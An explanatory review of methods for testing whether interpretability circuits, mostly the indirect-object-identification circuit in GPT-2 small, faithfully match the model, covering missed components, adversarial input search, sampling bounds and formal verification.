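GPT-2 small occasionally chooses the wrong name without any attack. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the published circuit makes the same mistakes. In 100,000 ordinary IOI sentences, the model preferred the subject in 884. They measured the circuit's agreement with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers:

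A_ok = share of the model's right answers on which the circuit chooses the same name

A_err = share of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit chooses the same name

Under mean ablation, A_ok was 99.5% and A_err was 15.2%, so when the model wrongly chose "John", the circuit usually chose "Mary". As with DoubleIO, the circuit does the task better than the model, which makes it a less accurate explanation of the model's behavior.

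This problem would barely affect an overall score. A circuit that always chose the indirect object would agree with the model on 99.1% of the sentences but reproduce none of its errors. The published circuit's faithfulness ratio, measured on the average logit difference, was 0.956.

The circuit predicts the wrong name far more often when the model does, so it responds to whatever causes the model's errors. But it reproduces few of them, and S2 Hacking cannot be the reason, because the subject is the only name that repeats in these sentences.

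To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add at particular positions. They ended up with 63 additions, each a head at one position, compared with 26 in the original circuit. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Agreement on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
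| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| Published circuit, biased towards the subject | 20.4% | 98.93% |

The last row is a control, needed because any change that makes a circuit choose the subject more often will reproduce more of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues raised the subject's score until the circuit lost as many right answers as the larger circuit had. This reproduced far fewer errors than the larger circuit did. Random additions with the same structure did better than the control, but reached at most 41.3%.

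The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the published one but no longer matched the model on 106 right answers. Overall agreement rose only modestly, even though the circuit is more than three times the size. The larger circuit is useful because it shows what causes the errors, which the published explanation leaves out.

One cause of the errors is the object being given. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the sentences unchanged, including one about giving someone a bone, but replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read if the object were a snack. This restored the right name for 107 of the 137 errors.

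They then repeated the replacement but held the output of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed, and 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through these heads, which are supposed to steer the Name Movers away from the wrong name. It isn't clear which property of a bone or a snack matters.

The other cause is how the model processes the correct name early on. The additions include five first-layer heads at the indirect object's position, which change how later heads recognise that name. The Name Movers then attend to it less, and the Negative Name Movers, which lower its score, attend to it more. Copying only this change into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

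These figures cover only the errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. It still does not reproduce 56 of the model's 225 errors, and those 56 may have other causes. Even so, the figures show a different gap from the one that the duplicated names exposed. The three-step procedure does not account for the object or for differences between names, yet both can determine which name the model chooses.

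### Sentences about keys

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object strongly affects how often GPT-2 small fails. They tested it on 300 IOI sentences with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences (93.3%) in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 7.5% of the others. When they regenerated the sentences with other random seeds, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%.

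To find the cause, they searched a sparse autoencoder's 24,576 features for ones that were more active when the model failed. The top feature was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its automatically generated label referred to cryptographic keys. This suggested that GPT-2 small confused two meanings of "keys" and that the confusion disrupted its choice of name.

Their own tests did not support the suggestion. Removing the feature should have improved the model's answers, but the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. The feature also ranked first in only one of the five sets of sentences. It seems to detect the word "keys", and so to predict failure without causing it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the cause could still lie in several features together or in an earlier layer.

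The scoring rule is another reason not to read this as a failure of the IOI circuit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as right only if the model's first word was the indirect object's name, while Wang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names. The overall accuracy of 79.7% in the first study is therefore not comparable with the 99.3% in the second. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) points out that a third word can outscore both names, and reports an accuracy of about 91% on its own IOI sentences.

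"Keys" may be a case of this. "John gave the keys to" could easily continue with "the", as in "the car" or "the owner". If GPT-2 small wrote "the", the answer would count as a failure even if "Mary" had a much higher score than "John". But it wouldn't contradict the circuit, which is meant to explain which of the two names gets the higher score.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the model's answers, so anyone can count how many of the 42 failures were the wrong name rather than another word. If most were "John", the word "keys" would be a far stronger attack on the IOI circuit than repeating both names.

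## How can the inputs and parts a circuit misses be found by search?

Researchers derived the duplicated-name attack from the explanation itself, but they can't use an explanation to predict where a mechanism it leaves out will matter. They therefore also search for gaps directly, either by ablating many combinations of components to find parts the circuit lacks, or by running many inputs to find those on which the circuit and the model differ most.

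### Backup heads

Every class of head in the IOI circuit had several members, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers to check whether they had missed any heads. This reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so they repeated path patching with the Name Movers still ablated. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors.

They named eight of these heads Backup Name Movers. They describe the selection as arbitrary: a head had to have an effect of more than 2% and not belong to another class. In the intact model, the eight heads behave in different ways:

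- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like the Name Movers
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both
- 11.2 attends more to the subject and copies it
- 9.7 attends to the second mention of the subject and copies that.

Two of the eight backup heads favour the wrong name until the Name Movers are ablated, so a researcher who studied only the intact model would not have identified them as backups. Ablating heads one at a time would not have revealed their role either, because the Name Movers would still have supplied the answer.

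Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the cause, but they did not test this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which should teach the model not to depend on any one part.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses conditional co-ablation to recover backup components when comparing two models' circuits. Those circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far from fully faithful, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the method would complete a larger circuit.

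### Greedy search over heads

A full test of completeness would ablate every subset K of the circuit's 26 heads in both the circuit C and the model M. There are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, such subsets. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps between C and M when they ablated ten random subsets and each class of heads.

They then used a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time:

1. Start with K empty.
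2. Draw ten heads at random from those still in the circuit.
3. For each of these heads, v, measure |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|, the change in the circuit's average logit difference when v goes too.
4. Add the head with the largest change to K and return to step 2.

The random draw sends each run down a different path. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the largest gaps between circuit and model, counting sets from partway through a run. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit also recovers 87% of that logit difference on its own, but this is a coincidence.)

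The rule in step 3 uses only the circuit's score, although Wang and colleagues describe the search as maximising the gap between circuit and model. If their code follows the printed rule, the search looks for heads that matter to the circuit and compares the circuit with the model only afterwards. A search that measured the gap at every step might find larger gaps. Either way, there may be gaps larger than 3.09, the largest they found.

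The search also weakens the case for the full circuit over the naive 13-head circuit. Random sets exposed large gaps only in the naive circuit, but greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.

Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing, because the sets mix heads from several classes. But all four sets they list include at least one Induction Head and at least one Previous Token Head. These heads help supply the position signal, so the model may have another route for it outside the circuit. Four sets are weak evidence, especially from a search biased towards influential heads, but it would be natural to look for such a route.

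A circuit with a large gap can still give the right answers on ordinary IOI sentences when none of its heads are missing. The gap matters more to someone who wants to change the model. For example, a researcher who ablates an incomplete circuit to remove a behaviour might find that the model can still do it.

### Why redundant parts stay hidden

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), attribute most incompleteness to parts that feed into an OR. They distinguish three ways a component can combine inputs from two edges. An AND needs both inputs, an OR needs only one, and in what they call an ADDER, each input contributes separately.

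They illustrate the three cases with pairs of edges in GPT-2 small, measuring how much the receiving component affects the model's output, as a KL divergence:

| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Only the first | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Only the second | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most circuit searches run the model on a normal input and replace one edge's value at a time with its value from a corrupted input, which is called noising. In the OR column, removing either edge alone lowers the effect by only 0.01, so each edge looks useless, but removing both eliminates the whole effect.

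Search methods differ in how many of the two OR edges they keep. ACDC, a widely used automatic method, permanently removes each edge that makes little difference before it tests the next. It removes whichever OR edge it tests first, which makes the other essential, so it keeps that one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each edge while all the others are still in place, so it misses both. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep while holding the circuit to a certain size. It keeps one OR edge, since the other would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

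Denoising instead starts with the model running on the corrupted input and restores one edge at a time. Restoring either edge of an OR brings back the effect, so denoising finds both. But it misses the edges of an AND, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, which at most doubles the computation needed for the search.

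To test the combined method, they removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and measured how accurately the rest of the model still did the IOI task. A lower accuracy is better, because it means that the circuit contained more of the mechanism. With circuits of 100 edges, the remaining accuracy was:

| Search method | Noising only | Noising and denoising |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 73% | 63% |
| EAP | 74% | 51% |
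| Edge Pruning | 76% | 66% |

EAP improved most, which was expected because it is the method that misses both edges of an OR. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone and varied less between runs.

Chen and colleagues then compared the gates that ACDC had found with the head classes in the IOI circuit. The edges of an OR gate nearly always came from the same class, as when several Induction Heads feed one S-Inhibition Head, while the edges of an AND gate usually came from different classes. This fits the idea that heads in the same class can substitute for one another.

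Chen and colleagues prefer removing the whole circuit to testing random sets K, because random sets give unstable results. With five random sets of two to five components, the standard deviation of the gap exceeded its average for two of the three standard methods. This is a good argument against averaging over a few random sets, but it doesn't apply to a directed search, which looks for the largest gap. With 30 random sets, the average gap was 0.3 for their own circuits and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the others. A greedy search would be a harder test of their circuits.

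The Backup Name Movers also don't fit the OR model exactly. Both inputs to an OR always carry the signal, whereas several of the backup heads do little for the right answer until the Name Movers are ablated. Denoising restores a head's output from the intact model, when these backups are contributing little, so it should find parallel routes more reliably than it finds these backups. A researcher can expose them by ablating the main heads first.

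### A million pairs of inputs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) varies the input to find where a circuit does badly, which none of the searches above does. It tests three published circuits: the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit and a circuit for completing docstrings. A docstring is a note in a Python program that describes a function's parameters in order. The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model without MLP blocks, and the model's task is to name the next parameter.

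For each task, they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones and combined them in every possible way, giving a million pairs. The corrupted IOI sentences mostly have three different names, so they have no single right answer. For each pair, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the full model on the clean input x. They then ran the circuit on x, but used resample ablation to replace the values on every edge outside the circuit with those from the corrupted input x̃. They measured the difference between the two outputs by

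D(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)) = Σₜ Mₜ ln(Mₜ / Cₜ)

where Mₜ and Cₜ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. They reported high percentiles of this divergence and examined the ten worst pairs for each task.

KL divergence is stricter than the logit difference because it covers every token in the vocabulary. A circuit that gave "Mary" the right logit margin over "John" would still score badly if it assigned "them" a higher probability than either. Wang and colleagues also used mean ablation to score their circuit, so a poor result here does not contradict theirs.

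In the original datasets, each clean input had its own corrupted version. For IOI, the two sentences shared the same place and object, and only the names differed. An appendix to *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* repeats the test with this pairing:

| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pairing, mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any pairing, 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
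| Any pairing, maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Original pairing, mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Original pairing, 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Original pairing, maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

The average divergence on IOI is high, though the paper's discussion focuses on how far the worst cases are from the average. If the model gave nearly all its probability to "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" only about 0.6%. Three quarters of the IOI pairs had a divergence above 4, so by this measure the circuit fails on typical pairs as well as rare ones.

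With the original pairing, the IOI mean is only about a ninth as large, so the failure seems to depend heavily on what the ablated edges carry. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing because neither the place nor the object is part of the IOI explanation. If neither matters, replacing the information about them should do no harm. The free pairing is a fair test of the claim that the circuit does the whole task, but the object can also affect the probability of words such as "the", and the explanation covers only the choice between two names.

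Some of the difference could also come from the wording rather than the pairing, if each sample used only one template. The ten worst sentences under free pairing all say that two people "went to" a place, while the ten worst under the original pairing all say that two people "had a lot of fun at" one.

Raw divergences are also hard to judge without a baseline. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train agents to choose a circuit's parts, divides the circuit's divergence by the divergence when every edge is cut, then subtracts the result from 1. A circuit scores 1 for a perfect match and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. The same calculation would show how much of the IOI task the circuit still does at a divergence of 5.15.

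### Patterns in the worst cases

Six of the ten worst IOI pairs under free pairing contain a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but become active when such an object appears.

These ten pairs are weaker evidence than they seem because some sentences recur. All four "kiss" pairs use the same clean sentence, about Erica and Justin, and five of the ten pairs share one corrupted sentence. The ten pairs contain only six different clean sentences. Three have a romantic object and three have a basketball, including the one in the worst pair. When the researchers grouped all million pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly at the highest percentiles, but so did some other objects and combinations of object and place.

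Another possible explanation is that components outside the circuit carry information about gender, which the ablation replaces with the wrong information. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name, the subject is a man, and every name in the corrupted sentence is usually given to men. Grouping the million pairs by the gender of the names would test this explanation.

The original pairing better supports the idea about romantic objects. Its ten worst pairs use ten different clean sentences, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight possible objects. The gender pattern disappears, since only three of the right answers are women's names. The circuit's mistake is also clearer, because its most likely answer is the subject in all ten cases. Zhang and colleagues found the circuit choosing the right name where the model chose the subject, so either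 can be right when the other is wrong.

For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs share a corrupted function whose parameters include "file". In all seven, the circuit's most likely answer is "file", even though the clean function has no such parameter. Edges outside the circuit must pass on enough information about parameter names to change the answer. The researchers could not confirm a general rule for which docstrings the circuit handles badly.

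The worst greater-than pairs are easier to explain. They combine a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. Only five two-digit numbers are larger than 94, but 98 are larger than 01. If the model spread its probability evenly over the larger numbers in each case, the divergence between the two outputs would be ln(98/5), or about 3. Someone could have predicted before the search that such pairs would score worst. In all ten pairs, the circuit's most likely number matches the model's.

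With the original pairing, the model and the circuit differ slightly in which answers they rank highest in the worst greater-than cases. For the year 1520, the model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are correct, but the circuit seems to lack the model's bias toward round numbers.

A circuit may be a good account of the task even if it scores very badly on one input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that adding edges to a circuit can make it match the model less closely on one input but more closely over the task as a whole.

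### Scores that do not match the outputs

Some of the divergences under free pairing are hard to reconcile with the outputs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list beside them. One of the ten worst IOI pairs has a divergence of 13.50. The model gives "Allison" about 90 times the probability of its second most likely word, so a divergence of 13.50 should mean that the circuit gives "Allison" a probability of around one in 730,000. But "Allison" is also the circuit's most likely word, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the most likely one must have a probability of at least about one in 50,000.

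The greater-than results have the same problem. The worst pairs have divergences above 5, even though the circuit and the model agree on the most likely number and give it similar scores. The two calculations may have used different settings.

The outputs listed for the original pairing do fit their scores, but the worst listed scores for IOI and docstrings are 7.07 and 8.73, below the summary's maxima of 8.83 and 9.97, so the lists and the summary may come from different samples. The code is public, and rerunning it on the listed pairs would locate the error. Until then, the IOI mean of 5.15 is less reliable than the evidence that the circuit sometimes outputs the subject's name where the model does not.

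### How many inputs the search needs

Random sampling can miss rare failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how large a sample must be for its upper percentiles to give a reliable limit on the true percentiles.

Let xₚ be the true p-th percentile of the divergence, so that a share p of all pairs falls below it. Draw n independent pairs, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the one at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin. This value falls below xₚ only if at least k of the n draws do. Each draw falls below xₚ with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

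P(the value is at least xₚ) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

In a simple case, the highest of 59 draws serves as an upper limit on the 95th percentile. This fails only if all 59 draws fall below that percentile, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The limit therefore holds with 95% confidence, but it may be far above the true percentile.

A tighter limit needs more draws. With a margin of 0.01, the researcher uses the sample's 96th percentile as the limit on the true 95th percentile. The exact formula then requires 1,282 draws for 95% confidence, and the limit is the 1,231st smallest value, or the 52nd largest.

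Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample can stray from its average, gives a simpler formula:

1 − exp(−2nε²) ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 14,979

This is almost 12 times as many draws for the same guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the value of p, so it must cover the case where draws are equally likely to fall on either side of the percentile, which has the greatest variance. At the 95th percentile, the variance is less than a fifth as large. A Chernoff bound, which uses p, requires 2,659 draws.

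The million freely paired inputs are not independent, because each clean input appears in 1,000 pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat them as only 1,000 independent draws, which they consider an underestimate. This gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with the same margin. With the original pairing, the million pairs are independent, which gives about 99% confidence with a margin of only 0.0005.

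A limit on the 95th percentile leaves out the worst 5% of pairs, whose divergence could be any size. The limit also applies only to the set of sentences the researchers sampled from. The IOI sample had only eight objects, so even a perfect limit would not cover sentences with "the keys", on which Moghadasi and Ghaderi found GPT-2 small often fails to produce the right name.

### Agents that write their own test inputs

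A language model can write test sentences that sampling from a researcher's words and templates cannot produce. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used one to examine the heads and MLP blocks in six published circuits, including two for IOI. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts from the task and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposes three to five hypotheses, writes prompts to test them, reads the results and revises its explanation. It can inspect a head's attention, patch a component's output and see which tokens the model under study predicts at each layer. On average, it ran 4.5 rounds of experiments per component.

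Some of its IOI prompts resemble the tests people designed. One repeats a name in an unusual place: "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave". Another replaces the two people with a company and its client, to see whether a head depends on names or grammatical roles.

The agent's experiments cast doubt on at least one published description. Earlier researchers called head 2.6 in an IOI circuit for Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently see it attend to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This is evidence against the label as a general description of the head, though the head may still attend to the previous token where the IOI task requires it.

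Letting the agent write new prompts did not consistently improve its explanations. A simpler system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked for one answer, did about as well. But Haklay and colleagues scored both systems by their agreement with published explanations, so an agent that correctly found a published description to be wrong would score lower. The comparison therefore can't show whether the agent is good at finding counterexamples.

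The agent may also have already known some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions, mostly correctly. When they mixed random noise into the experimental results, the agent's explanations became much worse only after noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. This suggests that the agent used the results to some extent, but IOI is a poor task for measuring how much such an agent can discover.

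Haklay and colleagues gave the agent the circuit's components and asked what each one does, so the agent did not look for missing parts. It also did not try to write prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's. It could do this by measuring the KL divergence between the two outputs on each prompt it writes, then starting the next round from the prompts with the highest divergence.

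## Can the absence of a counterexample be proved?

An agent can write thousands of test sentences without finding a counterexample, but there may still be one among the sentences it didn't write. A sampling bound on the 95th percentile doesn't rule one out either. A proof has to cover every input in a stated set. If the set is small enough, a researcher can run the model and the circuit on every input. For larger or infinite sets, the researcher needs a way to reason about many inputs at once.

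Neural network verifiers can prove that there is no counterexample in a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It works out the range of values each layer can produce. If these ranges are too wide to settle the question, it splits the region into smaller cases. It then either finds an input that gives a forbidden output, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

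### Two kinds of robust circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits that provably match the model throughout such a region. Let M(z) be the model's output on input z, and let C(z, a) be the circuit's output on z when the ablated parts take the values a. The researcher chooses a tolerance δ and a radius ε, which is the most any pixel may change.

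A circuit is input-robust around an image x if

|C(z, a) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x.

Here the input varies and the ablation values stay fixed (at zero, in the experiments).

A circuit is patching-robust if

|C(x, a(z)) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x,

where a(z) stands for the values that the ablated parts take when the model runs on z. Now the circuit's input stays fixed, and the ablated parts can take any values that an input in the region would produce.

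Verifiers normally examine one network, but these definitions compare two. Bounding each network's score separately would give a loose bound on their difference. Suppose the model's score ranges from 3 to 8 over the region and the circuit's from 2.5 to 7.5. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 5.5, even if the circuit's score is always exactly 0.5 below the model's.

Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their scores for the correct class. For patching robustness, the model half runs on z and passes the values of the ablated parts to the circuit half, which runs on x. The verifier then compares the circuit's score with M(x), which is computed beforehand.

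### Certified circuits in small vision networks

The experiments used four small vision networks. Three classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). None is a language model or has attention heads. The components were single neurons in the MNIST network and, in the others, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image.

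Each circuit covers only three images, which in the classification tasks all come from the same class. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes a check. The sampling version runs this check on the three images themselves, while the certified version runs it over the region around each image.

| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Size of certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
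|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper also gives 31 components for MNIST, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

The search rejects any removal that the verifier can't approve, so all the certified circuits are robust by construction. Their size is more informative, since robustness required only about one to three extra components on average. The sampled circuits were a weak comparison because their search never tested them on altered images. Trying a few hundred altered images at each step might have closed much of the gap in robustness in well under ten minutes, but it wouldn't have provided a proof.

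The certified circuits get larger as the region grows. On MNIST, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The TaxiNet circuits averaged 7.9 of the 8 filters at ε = 0.01. Circuits that contain nearly the whole network explain very little, even though they are easy to certify.

The results also depend on what counts as agreement. When a circuit had to keep the winning class ahead by at least half its original margin, instead of producing nearly the same score, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits were robust.

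For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found by zero and mean ablation. Between 33% and 63% of the uncertified circuits were robust, depending on the network and method. These figures exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. The certified circuits were about the same size as the uncertified ones, and slightly smaller on MNIST.

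This is a weaker test than ordinary ablation. The ablated parts take values from slightly altered versions of the same image, so they still carry most of the information about it. As ε approaches zero, they return to their original values, and even an empty circuit would match the model. One run that combined both kinds of robustness returned an empty circuit. The definition also allows values from other images. Using them would be closer to resample ablation, but the region would be larger and probably much harder to verify.

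Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve, but note that transformers remain a major challenge. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) similarly reports that there is little work on verifying transformers.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

Some proofs exist for very small transformers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, without any explanation of how the model works.

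The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to write shorter proofs, measuring length by the number of arithmetic operations needed.

For example, take the input 5, 20, 63, 8. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If the model is right on every sequence that contains 63, ends in 8 and has only 63, 8 and either 5 or 20, but not both, in the remaining places, it must also be right on the input with both. The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the worst order, which weakens the result only slightly because order has so little effect.

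Still shorter proofs consider only pairs of numbers and replace whatever they leave out with its worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy, average over models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

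The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives about 13,000, and it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. So a bound on accuracy limits the number of counterexamples but doesn't rule them out.

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same computation, but the better one considers two effects that depend on the same number together, while the cruder one uses the worst case for each separately. Some of the shorter proofs treat the head's attention scores as varying only with the size of the number attended to, and these generally gave tighter bounds for models in which that was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, however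 researchers found them, with a tight bound as a sign of accuracy and a short proof as a sign of simplicity.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Four matrices determine the attention scores, and simplifying their product introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the proof guaranteed almost nothing. In practice the errors largely cancel, but nobody has a short argument for why they must. The problem would probably be far worse in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and MLP blocks. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, though this would no longer produce a proof.

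### Checking every step on samples

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, gave up proof over all inputs but demanded more of the explanation. They treat it as a program with the same number of steps as the model, plus rules for translating the model's internal vectors into symbols and back. The program must satisfy four axioms at every step:

| Axiom | What must match |
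|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's symbols after running from the start, and the model's translated state |
| Component equivalence | The program's symbols after running this step alone from the model's translated state, and the model's next translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The model's answer before and after the program replaces every step so far |
| Component replaceability | The model's answer before and after the program replaces this step alone |

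Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution (ε is now an error rate instead of a radius). The prefix axioms are needed because errors might build up across steps even if each step is nearly right on its own.

The test case is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five true-or-false variables. The model is right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the explanation, the first layer collects each clause at one token, 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula under various settings of the variables, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

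To check the axioms, Palumbo and colleagues counted mismatches on test formulas and calculated an upper limit on the true mismatch rate with 95% confidence. The first layer's clauses matched on all 80,000 formulas, ignoring the order within a clause. The limit is still 0.0000374, so mismatches could occur on up to about one formula in 27,000.

The 34 neurons were harder to describe. In a simple description, each neuron responds to any of a list of settings that make the formula true. A more complicated one uses decision trees, which can also include settings that make a neuron less active. The limits on their error rates were:

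| Description | Wrong about at least one neuron | Changes the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who checked only the model's answers would have preferred the simple lists, which are worse at predicting what the neurons do.

However, the translation rules leave the researcher some freedom. Palumbo and colleagues translated "active" back into the number 2, although a neuron counts as active above 0.5. Without this higher value, the decision trees changed up to 24.9% of the answers. In a second case study, on a transformer that does modular addition, one step matched perfectly under one definition of equal values but never when they rounded the values to one decimal place.

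### Certificates for language models

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does cover GPT-2 small and the IOI task, but it certifies that the circuit is stable when the example sentences change. The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the search would find the same circuit if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of examples. It repeats the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the edges found in nearly all runs. On ordinary IOI sentences, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the uncertified one, and both gave the right answer every time.

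A stable circuit can still be wrong. The guarantee still holds if someone replaces a few examples with any other sentences, including ones that repeat both names, but a circuit that stays the same may lack the edges those sentences need. Anani and colleagues also measured how often the circuit answered correctly rather than how often it agreed with the model. On shifted prompts from a harder version of IOI, GPT-2 small answered correctly 79% of the time and the certified circuit 91%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 12% of the prompts.

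*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to proving something about a circuit's behaviour in a model of GPT-2's size. It verifies a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks, over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. To make this possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation steps after training and replaced some attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the altered model. They do not aim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end.

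### From a small region to a reworded sentence

Suppose a verifier could certify that the IOI circuit matches the model in a small region around one sentence. Because text is discrete, the region would have to consist of small changes to the vectors that represent the sentence's tokens. The certificate would show that the match doesn't depend on the exact values of those vectors. But replacing "store" with "park" changes one vector to another token's, which would normally be far outside the region. Adding a sentence about Mary's day changes the number of tokens, so no region around the original sentence, however large, contains the new text.

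A region large enough to include every name would also include blends of names that no text can produce, and the verifier might report one of these blends as a counterexample. If language models behave like the MNIST network, the certified circuit might also have to include most of the model.

For reworded sentences, listing and running them all makes more sense. The 15 IOI templates, with two name orders and 100 names, give 297,000 sentences before the places and objects vary, which is a feasible number to run on GPT-2 small. If a circuit matched the model on every sentence, that would prove the list contains no counterexample. The published circuit would fail this test because it reproduces few of the model's errors. A circuit that passed could still differ from the model on a sentence outside the list, such as one that repeats both names.

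## When a circuit fails on an input, is the circuit wrong or the test?

When a circuit's output differs from the model's, the circuit may lack a part that matters for that input. The values that replaced the ablated parts may also have caused the mismatch, or the scoring formula may have exaggerated it. The input may also lie outside the task the circuit was meant to explain.

### What replaces the ablated parts

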